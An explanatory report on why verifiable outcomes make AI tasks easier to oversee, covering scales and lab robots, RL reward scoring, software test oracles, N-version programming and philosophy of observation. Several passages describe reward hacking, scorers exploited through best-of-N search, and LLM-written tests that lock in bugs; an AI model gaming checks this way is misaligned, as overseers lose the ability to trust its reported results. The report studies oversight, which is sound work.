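# Why verifiable physical outcomes make some AI tasks easier to oversee than others

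## What it means to check an AI system's work

AI researchers call a task verifiable when someone can check reliably and with little effort whether an attempt succeeded. Arithmetic is verifiable, and so is much of programming, because a computer can run the finished program and compare its results with the correct ones. Writing a business strategy or choosing a line of research mostly is not. Physical tasks vary, because instruments can measure some outcomes in a second while others take years to appear. The distinction matters to developers, who now train AI systems partly by scoring their attempts automatically, and to anyone deciding how much of a system's work to accept without looking at it.

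### Two tasks

Suppose an AI system can read text and steer a robot arm. Its owner asks it to pour 20 grams of water into a cup, and to read two research proposals and say which is better.

To check the pouring, the owner needs to know how much water ended up in the cup, which she can measure by weighing the cup on a kitchen scale before and after. She doesn't need to understand how the arm works, why the system tilted the jug when it did, or how liquids flow. If she doubts the scale, she can test it with a known weight. A neighbour who repeats the reading will get the same number.

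In *FlowVLA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to pick up a coffee pot, pour 100, 200 or 300 grams of water on request, and put the pot down again. They used an electronic scale under the receiving container, specified as accurate to 0.1 grams, for the training labels and the final measurement, but the robot had no access to it while pouring. Pouring the right amount without the scale is hard because the camera images barely change as water accumulates, and more water leaves the spout after the robot starts to tip the pot back. A person checking the result only has to read the scale.

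No instrument can measure the quality of a research proposal. Someone comparing two proposals needs expertise and time to form an opinion, and an equally competent colleague may reach the opposite one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE* when they built a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They concluded that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for work this hard to verify, so they had experienced researchers score proposals, argue over their disagreements in pairs, and score again. Some disagreements were misreadings, which a conversation can fix, while others were about whether a technique would work at all. Discussing the disagreements and keeping only judgements that researchers held with strong confidence raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a wide gap in scores brought it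 to 77%, on the 92 pairs that were left.

The 77% measures only agreement. If experienced researchers share a mistaken taste, they will agree often but their labels will be wrong, and there is no known correct answer to check the labels against. Reviewers also don't always agree that much. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, a 2026 paper on training models to write proposals, three graduate students with reviewing experience compared AI-written proposals with ones drawn from published papers, and they were unanimous only 5 to 12% of the time.

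Some comparisons of this sort eventually get a factual answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a collection of 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labeled with the idea that scored higher on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. But somebody had to build and run both ideas to produce each label, which is the work that judging proposals is meant to avoid. The label also reflects only benchmark performance, and an idea that scores lower can still matter more.

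Physical outcomes can also be hard to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. The water is easy to check because the result is available within seconds, a cheap instrument can measure it, and nobody disputes what 20 grams means.

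### Outputs, outcomes and proxies

A system's **output** is what it produces, such as text, code, a plan or a stream of motor commands. The **outcome** is what happens in the world as a result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic to testing systems that act through software tools, uses the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

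A **check** is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work, and **ground truth** is the fact that its verdict should reflect. A **physical check** observes or measures an outcome in the material world, by eye or with an instrument. Researchers also use the term verifier for a program or model that does the checking during training, and software engineers have an older term, test oracle, for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. Anthropic compares three kinds of checker. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject valid answers that its author did not foresee. Models handle open-ended work better, but they are more expensive and their verdicts vary from run to run. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they set the standard against which developers calibrate the models.

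A check can pass bad work, which is a **false positive**, or fail good work, which is a **false negative**. These terms apply to the two opening tasks as follows.

| | Pour 20 g of water | Say which proposal is better |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Commands to the arm's motors | The answer "A" |
| Outcome | Water in the cup, and perhaps on the table | The owner funds A, and the project goes well or badly |
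| Ground truth | The mass of water in the cup | Whether A really is the better proposal |
| Check | A scale | The judgement of experienced researchers |
| False positive | The cup holds 12 g, but the gripper is pressing on the scale | The researchers endorse A, and B was better |
| False negative | The pour was right, but the scale has drifted | The researchers reject A, and A was better |

False negatives sound harmless, but they can mislead people about what a system is able to do. Anthropic describes coding tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. It also describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved through a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, although the customer got a better result than the test's designers had planned for. (The airline might have graded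 it differently again.)

Most checks measure a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. The weight on the scale is a proxy if the owner wants a dry table and an unbroken jug as well as 20 grams in the cup. Yang and colleagues count a pour as complete only if the robot also avoids excessive spilling, tips nothing over and sets the pot down stably. Of the completed pours with a recorded weight, 83.5% came within 10% of the requested amount. Of all attempts, including those where the robot never got hold of the pot, 53.7% were both complete and within 10%. The higher figure measures how accurately the robot pours, but the lower one is more useful to an owner who wants to know whether they will get their water.

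A weighing task in *Labference* (2026), a set of tests for laboratory robots, has the same structure. The robot must bring a balance to a target such as 180 grams by adding standard weights beside a sample of unknown mass. If the display settles at 130 grams, the robot should add the 50-gram weight. A pass requires the right reading, but also that the robot has chosen the right weights and let go of them, and that the load is steady.

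An overseer also has to know how a reading relates to the quantity being measured. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) describes a liquid-dispensing robot whose builders checked the dispensed volumes by weighing, with a correction for evaporation. On one attempt to dispense 100 microlitres, the measured volume was 79.7 microlitres before the correction and 91.9 after it. Without the correction, an overseer would have thought the robot dispensed about 20% too little, when the shortfall was about 8%.

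**Oversight** is people's ability to tell whether an AI system did what they wanted and to correct it if it did not. A check helps people detect a failure, but whether they can correct it depends on the task. The owner can empty a cup that holds 30 grams and start again, but she cannot get back a year spent on the wrong research project. **Autonomy** is how much a system may do before a person or an independent check must approve.

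### How a score becomes behaviour

Developers use checks for training through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system makes attempts, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A language model suits this because it picks its words partly at random, so the same question yields different answers on different tries. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Give the model a question and collect several answers.
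2. Score each answer.
3. Adjust the model's internal numbers so that the answers with above-average scores become likelier and the rest less likely.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes a well-known case in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and each answer received an "advantage", which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it. The advantage was the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the scores do not differ, so the question gives the model no direction in which to improve. The full method also limits how far each update can change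 the model. The first version of the model, R1-Zero, trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million scored answers.

Training equally reinforces a correct answer and an answer that fools the scorer if both get the same score. This is why errors in a check matter so much during training, and why researchers worry about **reward hacking**, which means earning a high score without achieving the goal it was meant to reward.

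The scores can come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, people look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

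P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so the scores show only how answers rank and how far apart they are, not how good they are in absolute terms. Once the reward model is built, it scores answers in the training loop in place of people. It predicts which text people would prefer, which can differ from the text that would serve them best if they acted on it.

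Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines the reward as a value that a program can compute from the question and the answer, often 0 or 1. The program might run tests on code, compare a final math answer with the answer key, or confirm that the output has the right format. According to Liu and colleagues, this changes what is difficult about training. With human preferences, the developer has to estimate a hidden score from noisy and conflicting opinions. An automatic check is usually less noisy, but on hard questions the model may succeed too rarely to have much to learn from.

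DeepSeek-AI used both kinds of score. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked box so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. No such rule existed for general requests, so the company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model supplied the preferences, judging each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. Using an AI's preferences in place of human judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

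*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program that checks the work gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery. The guide adds that such rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", and much of the debate over verifiable tasks is about how often that condition holds.

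A task that a person can check with a scale may still be too slow for this loop. Yang and colleagues used 758 demonstrations of pouring from the coffee pot, each a real pour by a robot under human control. The demonstrations were examples to imitate, so the comparison with DeepSeek's five million scored answers is loose, but the time water takes to pour limits how quickly a robot can repeat the task.

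### Three uses of a check

People who say that a check "works" may mean that it serves any of three purposes, and a check can serve one well and another poorly.

Training uses the score from each check to adjust the model. The check needs to be fast enough to run very many times, and a mistake in it does more damage than one wrong verdict because the model can learn to repeat whatever behavior the mistake rewarded.

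In acceptance, someone uses the check to decide whether to use one piece of work, and the model doesn't change. The owner looks at the scale and either uses the water or pours it out. A program can also make the decision. In what Liu and colleagues call best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Speed matters less here, and the harm from a single false positive is limited to one bad cup of water or one bad answer, unless the work can't be undone. A larger N brings back some of the problems of training, because a search through more answers is more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the scorer.

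The remaining use of checking is to decide how far to rely on a system in future. The overseer treats past results as a sample and draws a conclusion about work that does not exist yet and that perhaps nobody will check. Anthropic distinguishes two ways of summarising such a sample, by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and by the chance that they all do. If a system succeeds on 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is about 98%, while the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. The system is nearly always useful to somebody who can make three attempts and recognise a good result, but it fails more often than not for somebody who needs all three results to be good and cannot tell whether they are. The value of a modest success rate therefore depends on whether someone will check future work before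 accepting it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) builds a policy on this third use. People cannot approve every action as AI agents carry out longer chains of them, so the document proposes human decisions at set points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers could relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable. However, past checks justify relaxing oversight only to the extent that future work resembles the work already checked. A hundred accurate pours of water are decent grounds for letting the robot pour water unsupervised, but weaker grounds for letting it pour cooking oil, which flows more slowly and drips for longer, and for which Yang and colleagues trained a separate model.

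### Three views of what follows

Wei argues that how easily a task can be checked largely determines whether AI can learn it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. On this view, a good check is most of what people need to hand a task to AI. Critics reply that passing a check is not the same as doing the task, because a check measures only part of what people want and training pushes the system towards whatever the check measures. Others think that, with enough preparation, people can make hard-to-check tasks easy to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem.

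## The test-oracle problem in software engineering

Software engineers were asking how to check work automatically by the 1970s. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a software test into four parts: an input, the program, its output and the test oracle, which judges whether the output is correct. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it should return false, because years that divide by 100 are leap years only if they also divide by 400. Anyone can run the function on 1900, but judging the result requires another source for the correct answer, and for most programs such a source is hard to obtain or missing. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. It is relevant to all three views of AI because people often give programs as the standard example of work that is easy to check.

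### The oracle assumption

Testing depends on the tester being able to recognise a wrong output. In her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called this the oracle assumption and argued that it often fails. She counted a program as non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one exists in principle but is too difficult to use in practice.

Many programs are written to find answers that nobody knows. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, repeats Weyuker's remark that people who already knew the answer would have no need to write such a program. For example, a program might calculate the pressure at the centre of the Sun, where nobody can send an instrument to check the result.

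Other programs produce more output than anyone can read. A payroll program may print 50,000 payslips a month. A clerk with a calculator could check any one of them in five minutes, but checking them all would take about two years of full-time work, so she checks a few and assumes the rest are fine.

Weyuker's remaining case is a tester who has misunderstood what the program should do. Suppose the tester of the leap-year function believes every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. When a correct function returns false for 1900, she will report a bug. Her report is a false negative, but it may lead somebody to look up the rule. If the programmer has the same belief, the function returns true, the tester accepts it, and nobody has a reason to check the rule.

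Weyuker also pointed out that people can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. A negative pressure at the centre of the Sun is wrong, and so is a monthly payroll ten times the company's revenue. Such a check is a **partial oracle**, which can reject some wrong outputs but cannot confirm that an output is right. A positive pressure that is off by 30% would pass. A partial oracle is therefore more useful when more of the likely mistakes produce absurd results.

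### Where an oracle gets its answer

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if everything it accepts is right according to the ground truth (no false positives), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right (no false negatives). In general, no oracle is both. The test for negative pressure is complete, because the true pressure will always pass, but it is far from sound.

The survey then sorts oracles by where they get their information. The leap-year function can illustrate each type.

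| Oracle | Check on the leap-year function | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | Compare the output with a formal statement of the rule | Writing a precise specification and keeping it current | Mistakes in the specification, and anything it leaves out |
| Derived | Compare the output with that of an earlier version or another program | Finding something to compare with | Mistakes that both sides of the comparison share |
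| Implicit | See whether the function crashes | Very little | Any wrong answer that comes without a crash |
| Human | Ask somebody who knows the calendar | A person's time for every case | Whatever that person overlooks or misunderstands |

Even a simple formal specification is easy to get wrong. Barr and colleagues give the example of a stack, a store of items from which a program always removes the newest first. A plausible rule is that adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack as it was. The rule fails when the stack is full, because the program cannot add the new item and the removal takes away an old one. A tester can run the rule and the program side by side, but if their results differ, the tester learns only that one of them is wrong, and it may be the rule. Most software has no formal specification, and the specifications that do exist quickly go out of date.

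Testers without a specification often derive an oracle from the software itself. The tool Daikon, for example, runs a program on many inputs and keeps every candidate rule that held in all the runs, such as "this number is always positive". Some of these rules hold only for the inputs that were tried, so a person has to sort them. But in a study that the survey describes, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

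Implicit oracles take the least effort. A crash is a failure in nearly any program, so testers can feed in millions of random inputs and wait for a crash. This technique, called fuzzing, is good at finding security holes. It would not detect that a leap-year function wrongly returns true for 1900, because the function doesn't crash.

When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to check the output. Much of the research on this case tries to reduce the person's work or make the test inputs easier to understand. Software that generates test inputs tends to produce gibberish, and one group found that people judged results faster and more accurately when the input text looked like real words. The accuracy of a human check therefore depends partly on what the person has to look at. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to testing without an automatic oracle. Barr and colleagues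 collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012, and 56 of them were about this case.

### Checking answers against each other

Testers sometimes know how a program's correct answers should relate to one another without knowing any of those answers. **Metamorphic testing** uses such relations as partial oracles. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and others, and explains it with a program that computes the sine function.

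A tester who doesn't know the sine of 12 radians can still test a program that computes it, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. The tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12 (about −8.858). If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug.

Suppose the programmer has confused radians with degrees, so the program returns 0.208 for 12 and −0.154 for −8.858. The relation fails, and the tester has found the bug without knowing that the right answer for both inputs is −0.537.

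Now suppose the programmer has lost a minus sign, so that the program returns −sin(x). It gives 0.537 for both inputs. These outputs are wrong, but they match, so the program passes. The relation holds for every function symmetric about π/2, so a program that always returned zero would pass too.

Adding a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), doesn't expose the lost minus sign either, because reversing the sign of every output preserves that relation too. Checking a single known value does expose it, because the sine of π/2 is 1 and this program returns −1. Relations are easy to apply to millions of inputs, but a few answers from outside the program can rule out errors that the relations don't.

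The method works outside mathematics. Nobody knows how many web pages contain the word "metamorphic", but adding a second word to a search should not produce more results. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google and got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which fits the relation. They also give the relation that the shortest path from a to b should be as long as the shortest path from b to a. This holds for a footpath network, but in a town with one-way streets a correct program would fail the test. Someone has to know the task well enough to choose relations that hold, and Barr and colleagues describe automating that choice as the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

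### Comparing independent programs

Another way to test a program whose correct answers nobody knows is to have someone else write a second program for the same job and compare the outputs. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Engineers of critical systems apply a similar idea in N-version programming, where several versions run at once and the system uses the output that most of them agree on.

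*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that already used pairs of programs. The Airbus A310 had a pair for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much, because the crew could land without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red. Neither system needed a way to determine which program was right, because each had a safe response when the programs disagreed.

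Both programs could make the same mistake. Advocates of N-version programming assumed this would be rare because separate teams would make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California. Working separately from the same specification, each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that they had good reason to trust.

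Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But their failures coincided. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed.

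According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs overall if the programs had failed independently. In the experiment, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Comparing the programs' outputs would still catch some of these failures, because programs can fail on the same input in different ways. However, each item in the output was a yes-or-no answer, so two programs that got the same item wrong necessarily agreed on it.

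About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but several students checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be hard in a way that leads different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

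Advocates of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that critics had misstated it and stressed that it examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The experiment covered a single small program, and the original paper left open whether several versions might still be more reliable than one. Still, the result means that agreement between two programs is weaker evidence of correctness than their separate error rates suggest, and the strength of that evidence is hard to calculate.

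### When a check costs less than the work

For some tasks, mathematics provides a check that is cheap and has a known error rate. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in total. Suppose somebody hands over a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, a set of course notes, gives the test in a form that comes down to four steps:

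1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final lists are the same, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications. The test does this three times instead of multiplying A by B, so it needs only three million.

A small case shows how an error can slip through. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of the 50. There are four possible lists r:

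| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test finds the error whenever the coin toss includes the column that contains it, which happens half the time.

The chance of missing an error is at most a half, whatever the error and however large the matrices. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every coin toss is fixed except the one for that entry's column. Changing that toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two final lists, in the wrong entry's row, by the size of that entry's error. The gap cannot be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the mistake.

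Repeating the test with fresh coin tosses reduces the risk quickly. As Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, states, a wrong product survives k rounds with probability at most 2^−k, and a correct product always passes. Twenty rounds cost 60 million multiplications, 6% of the schoolbook billion, and miss a wrong product at most once in 1,048,576 times. (Faster methods of multiplying exist, which narrows the gap.)

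Unlike a typical test suite, this check has a guarantee that covers every wrong C, including one designed to pass, as long as whoever chose C did not yet know r. But it only confirms that C is the product of A and B, so it will still accept C if the user should have multiplied other matrices.

Adding up a ledger of a million entries takes 999,999 additions, and checking the total takes just as many. A checker who skips even one entry cannot know whether the total is right, because the skipped entry could be any number. The check can still be worth doing, since a second person may not repeat the first person's mistake. Labelling pairs of research ideas by building and running both takes a lot of work for a similar reason.

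### AI-written code and AI-written tests

Writing several versions of the same program used to be too expensive for most purposes, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to agents from five coding systems, running 23 models in all, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those had no failures on a million further inputs.

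The remaining programs again failed together. Two or more were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the company, the model or the programming language helped less than one might expect. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of this overlap came from one geometry error. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will contain them.

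Majority voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131 per group, compared with 387 per single program. One very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can outvote it. The share with no failures rose less sharply, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting therefore protects much better against one bad program than against a misconception that most of the programs share.

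Language models now write tests too, and they have more trouble with the oracle than with the input. *Nexus* (2025) reports a small study in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote tests from plain-language descriptions of programming tasks. Most of the faulty tests had the wrong expected output, including 89% of those for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

The source of the model's expected output matters. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of AI-based oracles and had to add a category to Barr's taxonomy for verdicts that rest only on what a model learned in training. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reached a verdict without any specification. This lets people test undocumented code, but leaves them with little to support the verdict if somebody disputes it. The reviewers also found that researchers more often assess these oracles by how closely they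 resemble an existing oracle than by whether they catch deliberately inserted faults.

If the model infers what the code should do from the code itself, it can write tests that treat a bug as correct behavior. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. Regression tests record what a program does now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. The researchers took 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write regression tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

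Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one case, the inserted fault caused an ordinary function call to produce an error, and the model wrote a test that requires the error, so the test would fail if someone fixed the fault.

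Even the few revealing tests would normally be lost, because existing tools repair or discard a test that fails on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them to count them. Between 83% and 91% of the harmful tests still protected their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed. A developer who later fixes the bug will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong. These were artificial faults, chosen because existing tests had missed them, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary bugs or stronger models. But any test generator that treats the code as correct will record the code's mistakes as expected behavior, and the consequences grow if developers then use the tests to score a model in training.

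An obvious remedy is to hide the code from whatever writes the oracle. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had language models write oracles from plain-language business requirements, without access to the program or examples of its output. The oracles agreed with the requirements more than with the program's actual behaviour, which is desirable because an oracle is meant to detect differences between the two.

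Written requirements leave gaps, however, and a tester may fill them by running programs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that an oracle built this way can be consistent and still wrong if the test input lies outside what the requirements cover. Suppose a function should return the average of a list containing at least one number. If several accepted programs return zero for an empty list, a test generator could record zero as the expected answer. A new program that reports an error for the empty list would then fail, even though the requirements don't cover empty lists.

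## What counts as observable in the philosophy of science

An oracle needs a source for the correct answer, and for work in the physical world the obvious source is observation. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what people can observe and how much an observation settles. They were asking whether to believe in things like electrons, so applying their arguments to AI oversight is this report's inference.

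The logical empiricists of the early and mid twentieth century wanted observation to be a neutral basis for testing theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), Carl Hempel proposed that observation reports should describe facts that different people can establish for themselves, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. The reading on a kitchen scale meets this standard because a neighbour who looks at the display will see the same number. But people read a pointer to learn about something else, such as a weight or a current, and much of the later debate concerns the inference from the reading to that quantity.

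### Jupiter's moons and the cloud chamber

Bas van Fraassen drew the best-known line between the observable and the unobservable in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, his rough guide is that something is observable if there are circumstances in which people would observe it if it were present to them. By "observe" he meant perceive with the unaided senses.

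Most people need a telescope to see the moons of Jupiter from Earth. An astronaut who flew there could see them without one, so van Fraassen counts them as observable.

Van Fraassen contrasts this with the cloud chamber, a container of vapour that physicists use to detect charged particles. A particle knocks electrons off atoms along its path, and droplets condense on the charged atoms, leaving a thin line of mist. The line resembles the trail behind a jet and forms in a similar way. But as the philosopher Ian Hacking retells the comparison in *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter, someone who sees a jet trail can look ahead of it to find the jet, or wait for the jet to land, whereas nobody can see an electron by waiting for it to land. Van Fraassen concludes that the chamber detects the particle, while people observe only the mist.

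### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Van Fraassen used the line between observable and unobservable things to define success in science. Scientific realists hold that science aims at true theories, and that accepting a theory means believing it, including what it implies about electrons. His alternative, **constructive empiricism**, holds that science aims at theories that are **empirically adequate**, meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. Dellsén explains in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that the "aim" here is the standard for a successful theory, whatever individual scientists may want. For van Fraassen, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to using it to design experiments and explain results, but doesn't have to believe that electrons exist.

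*Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) uses the example of light. People observe lit objects but never the light on its way to them. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box into which a lamp shines without lighting up the walls. Anyone who looks in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam, and then the object appears brightly lit. Ancient atomists thought that light was a stream of tiny particles, and nineteenth-century physicists thought it was a change in an invisible medium that filled space. Van Fraassen argues that somebody could acknowledge everything people had seen, and that a particle theory fits it, and still be agnostic about whether light is a thing at all.

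Van Fraassen argued for believing only that a theory is empirically adequate, because this is less risky than believing it is true. Even belief in empirical adequacy goes beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever make every possible measurement, but accepting that risk doesn't justify taking a bigger one. The realist Hilary Putnam had argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that fail, so the surviving theories will fit what people can observe, whether or not they are right about the rest.

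Training an AI system selects in a similar way. It reinforces whatever scored well, so a high final score is unsurprising and doesn't show how the system achieves it. Van Fraassen could tolerate this kind of ignorance about electrons, because two theories that agree on everything observable make the same observable predictions. An overseer is in a worse position. Suppose one engineer thinks a pouring robot judges the amount of water from its flow, and another thinks it has learned how long to tilt this particular jug. Both accounts fit every pour so far, but they predict different results with a narrower spout.

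According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen raised a related objection to constructive empiricism, that the evidence to date cannot favour the claim that a theory fits everything observable over the claim that it fits everything observed so far. The same limit applies when people use a record of passed checks to decide how far to trust future work.

### From a window pane to a microscope

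Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), attacked the idea of a line between the observable and the unobservable before van Fraassen drew his. He described a series that runs from looking through a window pane to looking through spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. It would be odd to say that people only infer the rain when the window is closed and observe it once the window is open, yet observation doesn't seem to stop at any later step either. Maxwell allowed that people can draw a line for a particular purpose, but he denied that they could use it to determine what exists.

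He also told a story about a scientist called Jones, who lived before microscopes and proposed that disease was spread by creatures too small to see, which he named "crobes". Disinfection based on his theory cut the death rate by 40% in ten years. Some philosophers in the story argued that crobes were convenient fictions, and others that the theory was merely a tool for making predictions. Then the microscope was invented, and people could see crobes.

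Van Fraassen replied that many distinctions are useful despite vague borders, as long as there are clear cases on both sides. He also thought Maxwell's series contained a break. A person can open the window, or walk up to what they saw through binoculars, but nobody can shrink to the size of a single-celled paramecium and look at it. He did not insist on exactly where to draw the line, and was content for others to count what they see through an ordinary light microscope as observed, provided they drew a line somewhere and thought it mattered.

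Paul Churchland objected that the line between observable and unobservable depends on accidents of the human body. People can change where they are but not how big they are, and he saw no reason why that should decide what they may believe in. He imagined creatures born with an electron microscope fixed over the left eye, who would regard viruses as ordinary visible things. Van Fraassen accepted that observability is relative to a community. If people admitted these creatures as fellow observers, viruses would become observable. Until then, people could treat the creatures as they treat a reliable instrument.

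In a later reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered newcomers who report seeing things that the existing members cannot see. Sometimes the members can reproduce the reports with instruments, but if they cannot, he thought they could reasonably withhold belief. An AI system that claims to find a pattern in sensor data that no person can see is in much the same position. Its overseers can test the claim against other measurements, but if none bears on it, they can judge it only by the system's past reliability.

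### Instruments that agree

Hacking thought that both sides paid too little attention to how people use microscopes. Biologists also act on the cells they view. They push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and watch fluid come out of the needle's tip. When an action has the expected effect in the expected place, they have good reason to think the cell is as it appears.

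Hacking also described an experiment by his teacher Richard Skaer. Electron microscopes showed small dots in blood platelets, and Skaer suspected that the microscope itself was producing them. He fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again under a different microscope. He then compared pictures from an electron microscope with ones from a fluorescence microscope, which works on almost entirely unrelated physics. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence for two such different processes to produce the same false pattern.

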